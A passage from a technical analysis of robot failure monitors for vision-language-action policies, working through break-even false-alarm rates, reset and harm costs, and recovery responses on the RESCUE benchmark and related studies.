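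p · d · c(T_f − t_d) = (1 − p) · f* · [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)],

and solving for f* gives

f* = p · d · c(T_f − t_d) / {(1 − p) · [1 + C − c(T_s − t_fa)]}.

For OpenVLA-OFT, the limit f* was 1.01%, but the monitor's measured rate was 7.25%, so never intervening would have been better. For π0.5, the limit was 0.45% and the measured rate was 7.04%.

### When half of all rollouts fail

More frequent failures make a monitor more useful, since it has more failures to stop and fewer successes to interrupt. They also make each false alarm more expensive, because the new attempt may fail as well. C therefore has to be recalculated for each failure rate. With p = 0.5 and successes averaging about 99 steps, as the OpenVLA-OFT figures imply, L is about 160 and C rises to 1.33. The break-even rate becomes

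f* = 0.5 × 0.879 × 0.0897 / (0.5 × 2.273) = 3.5%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other failure rates and adds an ideal detector, which flags every failure at the first step (d = 1 and t_d = 0). Everything else stays the same.

| Rollouts that fail | C | Limit for the real monitor | Limit for an ideal detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| 13.7% (measured) | 0.30 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
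| 33% | 0.72 | 2.4% | 6.8% |
| 50% | 1.33 | 3.5% | 10.0% |

Even with half of all rollouts failing, the real monitor's 7.25% would be about twice what it could afford.

### Why an ideal detector can afford so few false alarms

The researchers calculated limits of 2.78% to 3.32% for an ideal detector with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.02% to 2.39% with π0.5, depending on which successes it interrupts and when. These limits are low because failures are rare and a reset counts for much more than a rollout. A complete failed rollout of 220 steps counts as 0.227 resets, so a detector can save at most that much by stopping one. A false alarm counts as 1.241 resets, which cancels the savings from about 5.5 perfectly timed detections.

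About 137 of 1,000 OpenVLA-OFT rollouts fail. Stopping all the failures at the first step would save 31 resets, enough to offset false alarms on 25 of the 863 successful rollouts (2.9%).

If a reset counted as much as two typical successes instead of ten, the ideal detector's limit on false alarms would rise to about 11% of successes. The real monitor would still result in a loss, equivalent to 0.055 resets per completed task.

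The model also assumes that a new attempt fails as often as any other, even if the robot was about to succeed when the monitor stopped it. If the new attempt always succeeded in such cases, the penalty would be about 0.10 instead of 0.30, but the ideal limit would rise only from 2.9% to 3.4%. The reset itself accounts for most of the loss.

### How real monitors fared

The table gives the extra cost of stopping and resetting at every alarm, compared with never intervening. Each monitor's threshold was set for a 5% false-alarm rate. The timer has no sensors and stops any rollout that reaches step 168.

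| Monitor | Policy | Extra cost per completed task, in resets |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the gripper last moved | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.084 |
| Jerky actions | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.056 |
| Jerky actions | π0.5 | 0.070 |
| SAFE-style classifier | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.499 |
| Disagreement among sampled actions | π0.5 | 0.024 |
| Timer | OpenVLA-OFT | 0.004 |

With these weights, 0.084 resets count as much as 81 time steps, which is almost the length of a typical successful rollout. The timer did best because it rarely interrupts a successful rollout, since few last 168 steps, but it also saves little.

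The SAFE-style monitor ranked failures well but had by far the highest cost. Its threshold was set on validation data to target a 5% false-alarm rate, but on new tasks it raised false alarms in an average of 26.5% of successful runs. Lee and Har found something similar when they carried thresholds over to altered scenes. The disagreement monitor's false-alarm rate of 2.3% was low enough for an ideal detector, but the monitor saved too little time on failures to make up for even those few false alarms.

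RESCUE then chose new thresholds to minimise cost. In five of eight cases, the best threshold on the validation data was so high that it triggered no alarms in the test. Monitors did better when failures were more common. On the weakened OpenVLA-OFT policy, the SAFE-style monitor lowered cost in three of six tests. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per task, when 34% of rollouts failed.

Newer detectors come closer to the limit. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a monitor for π0.5 that caught 99% of 77 failures and raised false alarms in 3% of 88 successes. That false alarm rate is still above the limit of 2.0% to 2.4% that RESCUE gives for an ideal detector with π0.5, though with so few successes the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. The same monitor could do more good than harm with a policy that fails more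 often.

### Cheaper responses than a reset

These limits apply only to stopping and resetting. When the robot instead ran the recovery script at each alarm, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13. No monitor clearly beat never intervening on the two main sets of tasks, but the usefulness of the same alarms depended heavily on how the robot responded to them.

The detector in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* raises false alarms in 2.0% of π0.5's successful rollouts, in an evaluation where π0.5 failed about 5% of the time. Under RESCUE's penalties, that false-alarm rate would be too high if each alarm triggered a reset. Backtrack can tolerate it because a false alarm usually causes only a short retreat.

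RESCUE's script is also a weak form of recovery, since it doesn't return the robot to a checkpoint, so it can't show whether Rewind-IL's respawning would have rescued more of the 66 failures. *RoboRecover* offers some evidence that going back further helps. It started π0.5 from 200 disturbed states in the LIBERO simulator, and the policy completed 64.4% of attempts. Success rose to 74.0% when π0.5 started 30 steps earlier, and to 77.0% when a trained monitor decided when to go back. These results are close to a best case, because the simulator moved the objects back as well as the arm, and the test left out states from which other policies almost never recovered.

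A robot can also change its plan without stopping. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to predict what the robot should see if its planned actions work. If the camera images differ too much from the prediction, the policy rewrites the rest of its action chunk while the robot keeps moving. In simulated household tasks, this raised success on undisturbed rollouts from 61.4% to 68.9%, even though it turned 2.7% of successes into failures. The monitor's false-alarm target was 5%, above RESCUE's limit for an ideal detector, but a false alarm here doesn't force a reset. It requires an extra prediction and only sometimes makes the rollout fail. Liu and colleagues trained the monitor on failures as well as successes and haven't tested it on a physical robot.

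Some of the states that RESCUE labels "unrecoverable" may have been recoverable with more time. In a side test with π0.5, the researchers gave each branch as much time as a typical success takes, instead of only the time left. This changed whether 29 of the 55 failures counted as recoverable. They ran the test before correcting an error in how some camera images were restored, so the exact number is unreliable, but the result suggests that the time limit matters a great deal.

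An engineer can check whether a response helps by running a small set of tasks with and without it. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) propose 50 tasks for this in *The Intervention Paradox*. They studied language-model agents, but their rule follows from the same cF − bS trade-off as in Backtrack. Intervening helps only if the failure rate is above b / (b + c), where b is the share of successes it disrupts and c is the share of failures it recovers. In a simulated household benchmark, b was about 56% and c about 12%, so intervening helped only above a failure rate of 82%. The agent failed in 89% of tasks, and intervening raised its success rate slightly. On question-answering tasks, where the agents failed much less often, the same kind of intervention never helped and lowered one agent's success rate by more than 25 percentage points, although the failure predictor had an AUROC of 0.94.

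### When elapsed time reveals the failures

All 262 failures in RESCUE ended at the 220-step limit, while successful rollouts stopped as soon as the robot completed the task. The number of predictions the policy had made therefore separated failures from successes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. This count does not show what went wrong, and it is useless early on, when all rollouts have lasted equally long.

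This length cue can inflate the results of almost any monitor, because a longer rollout has more chances to reach a high score. The monitor that timed the gripper's pauses had an AUROC of 0.979 over complete rollouts, but only 0.637 over an early part of each task.

Other teams have found the same problem. In *Making two action heads agree* (2026), all 369 failures in a LIBERO-Plus test were timeouts, and the number of elapsed steps predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.997. The rollouts by Li and colleagues, described in the section on TIDE, showed the same effect.

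The effect may explain much of the gap between standard measures and RESCUE's costs. The researchers applied five measures of detection and timing to 15 combinations of monitor and test set. The monitor did better than the reference value in 61 of the 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 combinations had a clearly lower cost than never intervening. The 75 comparisons are not independent, because many use the same rollouts.

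Rollouts that end in a timeout can fail for different reasons. In one RESCUE example, the robot drops a loosely held block where it can't easily reach it, then keeps trying until time runs out. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) sorts failures by cause and lists only 0.2% to 2.7% as plain timeouts. In 12% to 30%, the robot got stuck or made no progress, and others involved displaced objects or bad placements. RESCUE's failures could include all of these, but none of its rollouts ended early because something broke. Such failures would leave less time to save.

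### Adding the cost of harm

RESCUE's costs cover only time steps and resets, so a rollout in which the arm breaks a glass has the same cost as one in which it stands still until the time limit. The researchers acknowledge that physical robots can cause damage the benchmark doesn't include. Because of this omission, the 2.0% to 3.3% limits are a poor guide wherever a failure could hurt someone or destroy something valuable.

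To include harm in the formula, let H be the average harm in a failed rollout without a monitor, measured in resets, and let v be the fraction of that harm that stopping at the alarm prevents. Detecting a failure then saves c(T_f − t_d) + vH. C also rises by pH / (1 − p), because any attempt can fail and cause harm, including the one that follows a false alarm.

The table uses the OpenVLA-OFT values for the gripper-pause monitor and assumes that an alarm prevents half of the harm (v = 0.5).

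| Average harm per failed rollout, in resets | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 17.8% |
| 20 | 31.9% |

At its actual rate of 7.25%, the monitor becomes worthwhile once the average harm per failure exceeds about 1.3 resets. If a reset takes a person five minutes, the harm reaches that level when one failed rollout in nine causes damage that takes an hour to fix. Rarer but more severe harm could also justify the monitor, such as an injury valued at 10,000 resets that happened in one of every 7,500 failures.

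Stopping can also cause harm, for example when an arm holding a full cup brakes hard. If false stops cause harm on average, a false alarm is worse and the limit falls further.

The alarm also has to come before the damage. However large H is, the break-even rate can't exceed d × v, which is 44% in this example. If only 5% of the harm came after the alarm, the limit would be 4.4%, and this monitor would increase the total harm. Its false alarms would make the robot start more attempts, each of which could break something before the monitor reacted.
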